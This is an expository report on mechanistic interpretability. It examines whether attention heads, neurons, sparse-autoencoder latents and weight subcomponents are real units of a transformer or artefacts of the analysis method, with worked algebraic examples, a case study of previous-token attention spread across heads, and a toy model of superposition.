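# Whether the Primitives Found in a Neural Network Belong to the Network or to the Method That Divides It

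## What a primitive is and how a network can be divided

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. A trained network is a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so researchers have to begin by dividing it into parts small enough to study one at a time. A primitive is a part that researchers treat as basic. They work out once what it does, then reuse that description wherever the part appears.

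Nothing in the list of numbers marks where one part ends and the next begins. As *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out, an analyst has to choose the unit before starting the analysis, and even so-called unsupervised methods rest on assumptions about which units are worth studying. Careful analysis afterwards does not correct a wrong choice of unit.

### The parts of a transformer

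The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It keeps a vector for each position, hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

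Attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, alternate with feed-forward layers (many papers call them MLP layers), which work on each position separately. Both use weight matrices, grids of numbers that are fixed by training and stay the same for every text. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one place for one input, so it changes with the text. Some methods divide activations and others divide weights.

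Elhage and colleagues observe that if one rotated every vector in the residual stream, and rotated the matrices that interact with it to match, the network would behave exactly as before. No single coordinate of the stream is therefore special. They call this having no privileged basis, where a basis is the set of directions along which a vector's coordinates are measured. The hidden layer of a feed-forward block does have a privileged basis, because a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would change the result.

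### Four kinds of unit

Attention heads and neurons come with the architecture. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. If $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j .$$

The matrix $W_V$ extracts what the head copies from position $j$, the number $A_{ij}$ sets how much of it goes to position $i$, and $W_O$ turns the result into a vector that the layer can add to the residual stream. Two more matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce a score for each pair of positions, and the softmax function converts the scores into the proportions $A_{ij}$, which add up to one for each $i$. Standard presentations stack the results of all heads and multiply the stack by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that applying each head's own $W_O$ and adding up the outputs gives exactly the same layer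 output.

Neurons do the same for a feed-forward layer. The layer computes $a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function (the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers by zero), and then multiplies by a second matrix:

$$m(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,a = \sum_k a_k w_k .$$

Each coordinate $a_k$ is a neuron, and $w_k$, the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$, is the vector it contributes. The network's designer fixes the number of heads and neurons, and later analysts cannot change it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) studies a small language model with four layers, each with six heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 24 heads and 12,288 neurons.

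The architecture may not settle what a network's units are, even for heads. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the layers of an attention-only transformer into a sum of paths from input token to output. Some of these paths run through two heads in succession. Such a pair, which they call a virtual attention head, has its own attention pattern and its own matrix for what it copies. Virtual heads mattered little in the two-layer model they examined, though they suspect that larger models depend on them more. However much virtual heads matter, algebra gives a second exact list of units for the same network without any learned method.

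Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a learned method. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It approximates each activation by a constant vector plus a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*,

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i .$$

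The left-hand formula is the decoder, with a direction $d_i$ for every unit. The right-hand one is the encoder, which computes how strongly each unit is active on this input. Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, which the analyst chooses. Without a constraint on the length of the $d_i$, one could halve every $f_i$, double the length of every $d_i$, and get the same reconstruction at half the penalty, with just as many units active. Bricken and colleagues therefore hold every direction at length one. Later variants, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) review in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$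 largest activations on each input.

The analyst chooses the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on a single layer of 512 neurons. They wanted more directions than neurons because they expected superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more properties than it has dimensions.

This report distinguishes features from latents, though many papers call both "features". A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, such as "this text is in French". A latent is one unit of a trained SAE, and it may or may not match a feature. Transcoders also have latents, but a transcoder approximates a feed-forward layer's output from its input, while an SAE reconstructs a single activation.

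Parameter decomposition leaves activations alone and divides the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues approximate each weight matrix by a sum of rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

A rank-one matrix, about the simplest kind there is, responds to the input along one direction, $V_c$, and its output always lies along another, $U_c$. Subcomponents from several matrices can combine into a larger parameter component. The analyst sets the maximum number of subcomponents, which may exceed the number of rows and columns of the matrix. Training leaves some of them unused.

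The term $\Delta$ is defined as whatever the subcomponents miss, so any collection of rank-one matrices, however badly chosen, adds up to $W$ once $\Delta$ is included. The method therefore needs further constraints to make the decomposition meaningful. It penalizes a large $\Delta$ and trains the components to be simple, so that few are needed on any one input and those not needed for that input can be safely removed in any combination.

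| Unit | What it is a part of | Who fixes the number | Do the parts restore the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Output of an attention layer | The network's designer | Exactly |
| Neuron | Output of a feed-forward layer | The network's designer | Exactly |
| SAE latent | An activation | The analyst | Approximately |
| Subcomponent | A weight matrix | The analyst sets a ceiling | Exactly, with the leftover $\Delta$ |

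### One activation in two bases

A small example shows why restoring the whole is such a weak demand. Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, $x = (1, 3)$. In the ordinary basis, with directions $e_1 = (1, 0)$ and $e_2 = (0, 1)$, it is one part $e_1$ and three parts $e_2$. Now take two other directions of length one, also at right angles to each other: $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $u_2 = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Then

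$$3u_1 + 1u_2 = (1.8,\ 2.4) + (-0.8,\ 0.6) = (1,\ 3).$$

Both descriptions are exact, but they use different directions, and the larger coefficient is on the second direction in one and on the first in the other. An analyst cannot use reconstruction error to decide which two parts are "there", because it is zero for both. The sparsity penalty does not help either, at least on this input, because each description uses two units whose coefficients add up to 4.

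More data can break the tie. The activation $(3, 4)$ is exactly $5u_1$, so its penalty is 5 in the $u$ basis, whereas the ordinary basis needs coefficients of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7. For the activation $(0, 5)$, the penalty is 7 in the $u$ basis and 5 in the ordinary one. The penalty therefore favours the $u$ directions if the training text produces many activations like $(3, 4)$, and the $e$ directions if it produces many like $(0, 5)$. So sparsity can select a basis, but the result depends on the choice of text and on the assumption that the network's real features are rarely active. Bricken and colleagues give reasons for that assumption (the features that researchers already know about seem to be very sparse), but it is still an assumption made by the analyst.

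If we add a third direction to the dictionary that points straight at $x$, one unit can represent $x$ instead of two, and the penalty falls from 4 to about 3.16, the length of $x$. In a large enough dictionary, every common activation could have its own direction in this way, which is one reason to worry about how much a dictionary's size determines its contents.

Weights can also be divided in more than one way. The matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged equals both $e_1e_1^{\top} + e_2e_2^{\top}$ and $u_1u_1^{\top} + u_2u_2^{\top}$.

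*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar picture for neurons. It starts with two features that lie along the two neuron axes and rotates both by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. The mixed responses result from the choice of coordinates. However, the axes can be rotated without changing the computation only where no nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. In the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, such a function does act on each neuron. This is a reason to treat neurons as primitives that does not apply to directions in the residual stream, but it does not imply that features line up with neurons.

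### Three readings of the question

When researchers ask whether a primitive belongs to the network or to the method, they could have in mind at least three different pictures.

One view is that the units exist in the network before anyone looks, and that a good method finds them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a similar idea, that features are the fundamental components of deep networks, as a core working assumption of the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the phrase "carving neural networks at their joints", which presupposes that networks have natural divisions, though it also concedes that current methods lack firm theoretical foundations. If this view is right, careful methods should converge as data and training improve, and disagreement between them is measurement error.

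The opposite view is that the method creates the units. An SAE returns a dictionary for any input, just as a clustering program returns clusters for any data. The labels people attach to the dictionary's entries may depend more on the text and the sparsity penalty than on anything the network learned. If this view is right, the same method should also produce plausible-looking units from an untrained network.

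On the remaining picture, the network permits several good divisions and rules out many others. In the example above, the $e$ and $u$ descriptions are both good, and a fixed rotation turns one into the other, whereas a dictionary with $e_1$ alone is bad because it leaves a squared error of 9 on $x$. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class, and they argue that evidence can at best identify the class. An analyst may claim only what stays the same across the class, and this is not a claim about which entities exist. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the existing approaches as compatible descriptions of computation at different scales. That may be so, but someone has to show it case by case, because two divisions that predict different outcomes for the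 same experiment are not both good.

The people who build these methods are often undecided about whether the primitives belong to the network. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. They remain agnostic, but note that finding similar features in different models suggests that the features exist in some sense beyond any one model. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to find a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

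### Canonical units and the tests

Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition useful if people can interpret when each unit is active and how it affects later layers, and if the units together account for a good part of what the layer does. Two quite different decompositions could meet these conditions. Leask and colleagues define a stricter standard, a canonical set of units, which must be unique (there are no variant sets), complete (it contains every feature needed) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They are unsure whether any such set exists. If SAEs fail to find one, that is evidence against using SAEs to find canonical units, but the network might still have them.

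Six tests bear on the question, and no single one decides it.

- Same result across seeds. Training an SAE or a parameter decomposition starts from random numbers, which a seed determines. An analyst can train twice with different seeds and count how many units have a close partner in the other run. Order, sign and scale should not count as differences; Shi and colleagues define the identification of directions with just this allowance. Heads and neurons pass by default, because nobody trains anything to find them, so a pass is not worth much alone.
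- Stability when settings change. The settings include the size of the dictionary, the strength of the penalty and the variant of the method. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls an explanation identifiable when, under fixed standards of validity, exactly one explanation meets them. Changing a setting changes the standards, so this asks for more than agreement between seeds.
- Completeness. If units from another dictionary lower the reconstruction error when an analyst adds them to the first, the first one missed something.
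- Atomicity. The analyst tries to rewrite a unit as a combination of a few more general ones. Algebra cannot settle this, since $u_1$ is $0.6e_1 + 0.8e_2$ while $e_1$ is equally $0.6u_1 - 0.8u_2$. Some further rule has to say which pieces are the simpler ones.
- Comparison with a random control. The analyst applies the same procedure to a network with random weights, or uses a dictionary that training has barely moved from its random start. A score that stays high there is no evidence of learned structure, and Joshi and colleagues warn that automated scores for descriptions of latents can do exactly that.
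- Agreement with causal intervention. The analyst removes a unit or changes its value, runs the rest of the network, and checks the output against the unit's supposed role. For SAEs this is a fairly independent check, because, as Bricken and colleagues note, training makes no use of a direction's effects on the model's output. Joshi and colleagues set a limit on what success means: it supports a claim about this intervention under the conditions tested, and falls short of showing that the unit is *the* mechanism.

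## Attention heads and the previous-token behaviour

Most earlier work on attention layers used the head as its main unit of analysis, as Bushnaq and colleagues note before arguing for a different one. The choice was natural because the architecture already separates the heads, and some of them have roles that can be described in a short sentence, such as attending to the token just before the current one. Probably every language model has some version of this behaviour. It makes a good test case because it is simple enough that it should belong to a single head if any behaviour does.

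### Two matrix products in each head

The score that a head gives to a pair of positions is the dot product of a query, $W_Q x_i$, and a key, $W_K x_j$, and each head applies softmax to its own scores only. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the whole head is

$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\big(x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j\big), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect a head's output only through their product, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ only through theirs. Elhage and colleagues build their analysis on these two products, which they call the query-key circuit (which determines where the head attends) and the output-value circuit (which determines what it moves). An analyst can study the two circuits separately. In a model with only attention layers, one can run the model on a text, save every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. The output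 scores are then a linear function of the input tokens.

In a one-layer model, each head contributes what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier source token, the current token, and a next token whose probability rises. If one head supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its query-key circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its output-value circuit makes "mind" and "bay" more likely. Because the output-value circuit's only input is "keep", it raises both words whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw errors of this kind. Two heads could have avoided the error by handling the phrases separately. This is decent evidence that the head is a real unit of the network, because the error depends on one head handling both phrases.

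Some heads in these small models also had general roles. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads were significantly engaged in copying by an eigenvalue-based measure, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that token or similar ones. A few heads were mainly positional, and one of them attended to either the current token or the previous one.

Researchers found induction heads, which continue repeated text, in two-layer models. Suppose a text contains "Anna Kowalski" and, much later, "Anna" again. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about the first "Anna" to the position of "Kowalski". An induction head in the second layer matches the later "Anna" against that information, attends to "Kowalski" and raises the probability that "Kowalski" comes next. Induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers, which fits this account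 because the second head depends on the output of the first. The explanation treats heads as parts with known roles that combine into a larger mechanism, as researchers want primitives to do.

Elhage and colleagues expected induction heads to remain at least partly relevant in much larger models. They also noted that a head may have a weight of zero for some token only because another head already attends to that token and does the same job. Reading one head's weights alone can therefore mislead an analyst.

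### What the layer's function fixes

Some of the numbers inside a head are facts about what the network computes, and others are not. The separate matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the second group. Take any invertible square matrix $M$ of the head's dimension, and replace $W_Q$ by $MW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $M^{-\top}W_K$. Then

$$(MW_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} W_K = W_Q^\top W_K ,$$

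and every attention score stays the same. For example, the query $(3, 1)$ and the key $(1, 2)$ have the dot product 5. If $M$ multiplies the first coordinate of queries by 10, it divides the first coordinate of keys by 10, which gives $(30, 1)$ and $(0.1, 2)$. The dot product is still 5, but the query's length has gone from about 3.2 to about 30, and it now points almost entirely along the first axis. The same trick works for $W_V$ and $W_O$.

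Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, draw a general rule from such cases. If changing the weights alters a measured quantity but not the function, the quantity is a property of the parameterization (the particular weights that express the function), not of the model. By this rule, the lengths of queries and keys are properties of the parameterization, and so are the angles between two queries or between two keys.

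Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that if two attention layers with the same number of heads give the same output for every sequence, their heads can be paired so that the query-key and value-output products match within each pair. The function a layer computes therefore determines both products for each head, except for the order of the heads. The proof assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer share the same query-key product, conditions that trained weights should nearly always meet.

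The assumption of distinct query-key products matters because two heads with the same product would have the same attention pattern $A$. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are their output-value products, their joint output would be $\sum_j A_{ij}(B_1 + B_2)x_j$. One could shift any amount from $B_1$ to $B_2$ without changing this output, so the function would determine only their sum. A head is therefore mathematically distinct only if it has its own attention pattern. When Tran and colleagues say that each head plays "its own unique role", this means only that no head's output is a weighted sum of the others' outputs, and a person may not recognise the role. The theorem also concerns a single layer and all possible inputs, so two layers that differ in principle might still agree closely on the activations that real text produces.

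Many current models, including the one that Bushnaq and colleagues study, use rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score for two tokens at offset $\tau$ then contains $W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$, with a rotation $R_\tau$ between the two matrices, and $M$ no longer cancels in general. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that the only remaining freedom is to rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates. For a head of dimension 128, this cuts the free choices in $M$ from 16,384 numbers to 128. The head-level products remain, now one for each offset, and heads still match one to one under similar conditions. However, multiplying all of a head's queries by 10 and dividing its keys by 10 still leaves the scores unchanged, so lengths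 are no more meaningful than before.

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) derives the matching result for this case. The heads of a group share one $M$ for queries and keys and another for values and outputs, and each head's own products stay fixed.

An experiment by Tran and colleagues shows how much this freedom matters when comparing training runs. They reset the first attention layer of trained transformers to random weights and retrained it with several seeds, keeping everything else frozen. Then they blended the weights of two retrained versions in varying proportions and measured how much the loss rose. In six-layer models with four heads per layer, reordering the heads to match left 62 to 91% of the rise seen without matching. When they also aligned the matrices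 inside each matched pair of heads, only 7 to 12% remained. This suggests that heads from separate runs correspond, and that comparing their raw query and key matrices obscures the correspondence.

But the frozen layers may have forced much of that agreement. When Tran and colleagues retrained whole models on large datasets, they found no low-loss path between runs, despite trying many head orders and seeds. They cannot certify that their alignment was the best available, so such a path may still exist.

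### The case of head L1H1

A behaviour can span several attention heads, even though each head has a fixed boundary. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the previous-token behaviour in layer 1 of their small model (the second layer, since they count from zero), whose heads are L1H0 to L1H5. On average, L1H1 puts around 60% of its attention on the preceding token, enough for someone who works with heads to call it the previous-token head. The rest of its attention goes elsewhere, and several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to the previous token.

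This layer has six attention heads, but the decomposition uses 15 rank-one subcomponents for $W_Q$, 48 for $W_K$, 226 for $W_V$ and 97 for $W_O$.

To see how one subcomponent can involve several heads, note that the query matrices of all six heads are stacked in a single $W_Q$ with 768 rows. A query subcomponent $UV^\top$ has one reading direction $V$, which all heads share, and a long output vector $U$ made of six slices of 128 numbers, one for each head. On each token, it takes a single number from the residual stream, $V^\top x$, and each head's query receives that number times the head's own slice. Key subcomponents work the same way. The score of head $h$ between two tokens at offset $\tau$ is then a sum over pairs of a query subcomponent $c$ and a key subcomponent $c'$:

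$$s^h_\tau = \sum_{c,\,c'} \big(V_{Q,c}^\top x_i\big)\,\Big[(U_{Q,c}^h)^\top R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^h\Big]\,\big(V_{K,c'}^\top x_j\big).$$

The bracket does not depend on the text. Bushnaq and colleagues adjust it for length and sign, then use it to measure how strongly a pair interacts in each head at each offset. The bracket is a better measure than query length because $M$ cancels in it.

The query subcomponent q:316 and the key subcomponent k:329 have the largest norms in their matrices. By the method's own estimate, they are causally important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, meaning that removing them would change the model's output. Their interaction is strong at small offsets and weak or negative at larger ones, both in L1H1, where each has its largest norm, and in other heads.

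Most query and key subcomponents in the layer have nonzero norm in every head, which first suggested that a computation was spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only "weak evidence". Comparisons of norm between heads are weaker still, because an invertible matrix $M$ can change a head's queries without changing its attention scores, provided the keys are changed to compensate. For example, multiplying the queries of L1H1 by 10 and dividing its keys by 10 would make q:316 look far more concentrated in L1H1 and k:329 far less, but would leave every attention score the same. The only reliable distinction is between a zero slice and a nonzero one, since no invertible $M$ can turn one into the other.

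So they removed query subcomponents one at a time and recorded the average attention at each offset over a set of prompts. Without q:316, attention to recent tokens fell steeply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any of the others had no distinguishable effect. In a narrower intervention on individual prompts, they subtracted only the contribution of the pair q:316 and k:329 from the attention scores. This destroyed attention to the recent past in every head where it had been strong or moderate.

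### What the ablation shows

These results show causally that attention to recent tokens in several heads depends on q:316, particularly on its interaction with k:329. This is enough to reject the idea that previous-token behaviour in this layer belongs to L1H1 alone. The contrast with the other 14 query subcomponents is less informative than it looks, because most subcomponents in the layer are active on only a fraction of tokens, and removing a rarely active one cannot change an average much.

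The narrower intervention matters because removing q:316 disrupts more than previous-token attention. q:316 also interacts with k:119, a key subcomponent that is active on punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and", and is causally important on 16% of tokens. Together they produce attention to earlier syntactic boundaries, such as the last full stop. So neither q:316 nor L1H1 is a dedicated previous-token unit. The pair targeted by the narrower intervention is a better candidate, which is a little awkward for a method whose basic units are single subcomponents.

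Removing q:316 takes out all six slices at once, so it does not show whether the heads carry out one computation together. Because the heads of a layer run in parallel, removing the slice in L1H1 alone could not change the attention pattern of L1H2 or any other head in that layer. The ablation would therefore lower recent attention in all the affected heads whether the slices formed a single mechanism or were separate mechanisms with a common input. The difference could appear only further downstream. Testing for it would require removing slices singly and in groups, and checking whether the combined effect on the model's output differs from the sum of the separate effects.

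Bushnaq and colleagues examine what information the heads move. Each head's output-value product has rank 128, so the head can read from and write to only a small subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. They compared these subspaces for the five heads that seem at least weakly involved in the previous-token behaviour (all except L1H4), giving more weight to directions along which the data vary. The subspaces the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less, and those they write to overlapped about as much or slightly more. They call these effects very weak. Their tentative explanation is that several heads together can carry more information from the previous token than one head could.

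If that is right, the heads share a rule about where to attend but differ in what they move. A complete description would need to include both the shared previous-token rule and what each head moves.

### How much of the spread the method builds in

A subcomponent spans all six heads unless training makes five of its slices vanish. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is the default. But anyone who prefers head-sized pieces can undo the spread exactly:

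$$UV^\top = \sum_{h=0}^{5} U^{(h)}V^\top ,$$

where $U^{(h)}$ keeps the slice for head $h$ and has zeros everywhere else. Each term on the right is a rank-one matrix confined to one head, and the terms add up to the original matrix. Reconstruction alone thus gives no reason to prefer one subcomponent across six heads to six subcomponents with one head each.

The training penalty does give a reason to merge the slices, because it grows with the number of subcomponents that a token needs. If a token needs all six slices, the penalty is one unit for the version on the left and six for the version on the right. For a subcomponent that matters on 96.7% of tokens, this difference applies almost all the time. The penalty therefore favours merging the slices of different heads whenever the heads respond to the same direction in the residual stream at the same times, even if each head then does something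 different with the result.

To attend to the previous token whatever it is, a head needs a part of its query and a part of its key that hardly change from one token to the next, so that the score depends mainly on the rotation $R_\tau$. Any direction along which the residual stream is roughly constant would do, so several heads might easily end up using the same one. The near-constant importance of q:316 and k:329 makes it plausible, but does not prove, that these two subcomponents supply something like a constant input. The slices would then give each head its own preference for certain offsets.

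However, the method does not spread every subcomponent evenly across heads. The query subcomponent q:308, which is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs such as "seems" and "remains", has most of its norm in L1H3, less in L1H5 and a negligible amount in the other heads. Norms alone are a poor guide, but the interactions follow the same pattern. The strongest offset-dependent interactions of q:308 are with k:218, which responds to "it", and k:485, which responds most strongly to "there". Both interactions are strongest in L1H3, followed by L1H5, and they help detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are". Since the method can produce a subcomponent concentrated mostly in one head, it has not simply imposed the spread of q:316. Several heads in this network do seem to respond to a common direction, but the method counts their responses as one unit because of the penalty.

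Treating a subcomponent that spans several heads as one unit could be justified if the heads' effects cancel each other, because the unit would then capture something that no single head contains. One could test this on the tokens where the method marks the subcomponent as unimportant, meaning that removing all of it does no harm. If removing its slices separately on those tokens did cause harm, the effects would be cancelling. Otherwise, splitting the subcomponent by head would lose only brevity. For q:316, it would be more useful to check whether the output on the many tokens that do need it depends on all six slices or mostly on the one in L1H1.

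### What the separate softmax leaves to the head

The contributions of different subcomponent pairs add up within a head but not across heads, because each head applies softmax to its own total. Suppose a pair adds 2 to the score of the previous token in two heads, each with only one other token to attend to. In the first head, the other token has a score of 0, so the previous token gets 88% of the attention. In the second, a different pair has given the other token a score of 3, so the previous token gets only 27%. Removing the pair lowers attention to the previous token by 38 percentage points in the first head and by 22 in the second. The pair contributes the same amount to the score in both heads, but its effect on attention depends on everything else that enters the same softmax.

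Attention to syntactic boundaries looks like a real example of a behaviour that varies between heads. The pair q:316 and k:119 contributes to it in most heads of the layer, but at different distances. L1H4 seems to attend to boundary tokens many positions back, L1H0 and L1H5 to ones a few positions back, and L1H2 only weakly and at very short range. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that competition from other pairs may explain why some heads attend only to recent boundaries. Whether or not that is the reason, the pair's range has to be given separately for each head.

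The softmax also makes it hard to compare interaction strengths across heads. Adding the same number to all of a head's scores leaves its attention unchanged, but multiplying them changes it. Scores of 1 and 0 give attention of 73% and 27%, whereas scores of 2 and 0 give 88% and 12%. To put all heads on one scale, Bushnaq and colleagues subtract each head's mean interaction strength and divide by its standard deviation. They reason that separate softmaxes make differences in average and in scale irrelevant, which is true of the average but not of scale. After standardization, a pair can look equally strong in a head with sharply focused attention and in one whose attention is nearly flat. The standardized values are therefore a better guide to which pair dominates within a head than to how much each head contributes to the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues had already met a related problem,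 and saw no clearly right way to normalize query-key weights across different queries. The ablation of q:316 avoids the difficulty because it measures the attention that each softmax produces.

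## Neurons and superposition

Attention heads are distinct units because each has its own softmax. Neurons are arguably distinct for a similar reason, since the nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer acts on each of them separately. But many researchers stopped treating neurons as primitives because so many they inspected responded to several unrelated things. Recent results suggest they gave up on neurons too soon, at least for some purposes.

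### What the nonlinearity fixes

A feed-forward layer computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$. Suppose an analyst multiplies $W_{\text{in}}$ by an invertible matrix $R$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $R^{-1}$, the same move that left attention scores unchanged. For the layer's output to stay the same whatever the other weights are, $R$ has to satisfy

$$\sigma(Rz) = R\,\sigma(z) \quad \text{for all } z .$$

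ReLU turns $z = (1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If $R$ rotates by 45 degrees, then $Rz = (1.41, 0)$, ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The rotated layer therefore keeps a $-1$ that the original layer replaced with 0. Swapping the two coordinates or multiplying one of them by 10 preserves the layer's output, provided that $W_{\text{out}}$ undoes the change. For ReLU, the matrices that preserve the output in this way are exactly those that reorder the neurons and rescale each by a positive number.

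With other nonlinearities, slightly different changes to the neurons preserve the layer's output. Rescaling changes the shape of the curve of GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, so the neurons can mainly just be reordered. In the gated layers of models such as Llama, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity. An analyst can multiply the other by any nonzero constant and divide the neuron's weights in $W_{\text{out}}$ by the same constant. Because that constant can be negative, the sign of a Llama neuron is a convention.

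ReLU neurons also put bends in the function that the network computes. As Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and applies a single affine map (a linear map plus a constant) in each. The boundaries lie where some neuron crosses zero. For a single layer, one could in principle locate the neurons from inputs and outputs alone by looking for the bends. The exception is a group of neurons that always switch on together, because output can be moved from one to another without changing the function, much as it can between two heads with the same attention pattern.

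The residual stream has no such protection, though it cannot be rotated entirely freely. Many transformers normalise the stream before each layer. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of all coordinates, which singles out the direction where all coordinates are equal. RMSNorm, used in Llama, only divides by a measure of the vector's length, which rotations preserve. Both usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned constant, but the next weight matrix can absorb it. Training also depends on the choice of coordinates, because Adam, the usual optimiser, scales the update to each weight by that weight's own past gradients. Some coordinates of the stream may therefore end up looking special even though the function the network computes does not require it.

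So neurons pass a test that the coordinates of the residual stream fail, but the test only shows that a unit is mathematically distinct. A unit can pass it and still respond to several properties of the text. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a privileged basis as one where the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinates. ReLU encourages this because, when a neuron carries only one feature, it can cut off weak values of that feature without disturbing any other. When a neuron carries a mixture, the network has to apply one threshold to the sum. But a network with more features than neurons may still do better by allowing mixtures.

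### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied this possibility in 2022 with toy models, small networks that squeeze a list of known features into a shorter vector and then try to recover them. In these models, as Shi and colleagues set out, the hidden vector is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i .$$

When the features were sparse (rarely active), the trained models represented more of them than the vector had dimensions.

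Suppose there are five features and two dimensions. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so some overlap is unavoidable. The most even arrangement is a pentagon, with the five directions 72 degrees apart. The cosine between neighbours is then 0.31, and between directions that are not neighbours it is −0.81. To read feature $i$, take the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$:

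$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(\theta_{ij})\, f_j .$$

The sum on the right is interference. Numbering the features around the pentagon and giving each active feature the value 1 produces these readings:

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
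| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A simple nonlinear decoder can identify the active feature in the top row. It subtracts 0.31 from every reading and applies ReLU, which leaves 0.69 for feature 1, down from 1, and zero for the rest. When features 1 and 2 are both active, it returns exactly 1 for each and zero for the rest. When features 1 and 3 are both active, it fails, returning 0.31 for feature 2, which is inactive, and zero for the two active features. No decoder could fix this, because $w_1 + w_3$ equals $0.62\,w_2$, so the hidden vector is the same one that feature 2 alone would produce at a value of 0.62.

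Sparsity makes such failures rare. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.1% of inputs. Half of the possible pairs are neighbours, which the decoder handles. Giving two features their own axes and dropping the other three would lose at least one active feature on about 3% of inputs. At 50% activity, two or more features are active together on 81% of inputs, so the pentagon is a poor choice.

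Whether a network has more features than dimensions also depends partly on the decoder used to read it, even before anyone trains an SAE to look for those features. Shi and colleagues consider two features in a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. They therefore define superposition relative to a class of decoders and a permitted error.

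A single coordinate in the pentagon is hard to interpret. The first coordinate of the five directions is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds to every feature. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several features. Each coordinate still responds to at least four of the five features after any rotation of the pentagon, because no two directions lie on the same line and so at most one can be at right angles to a given axis. A rotation can give two perpendicular features their own axes if they are merely out of line with the neuron axes, but no choice of two axes can do this for the five features in superposition.

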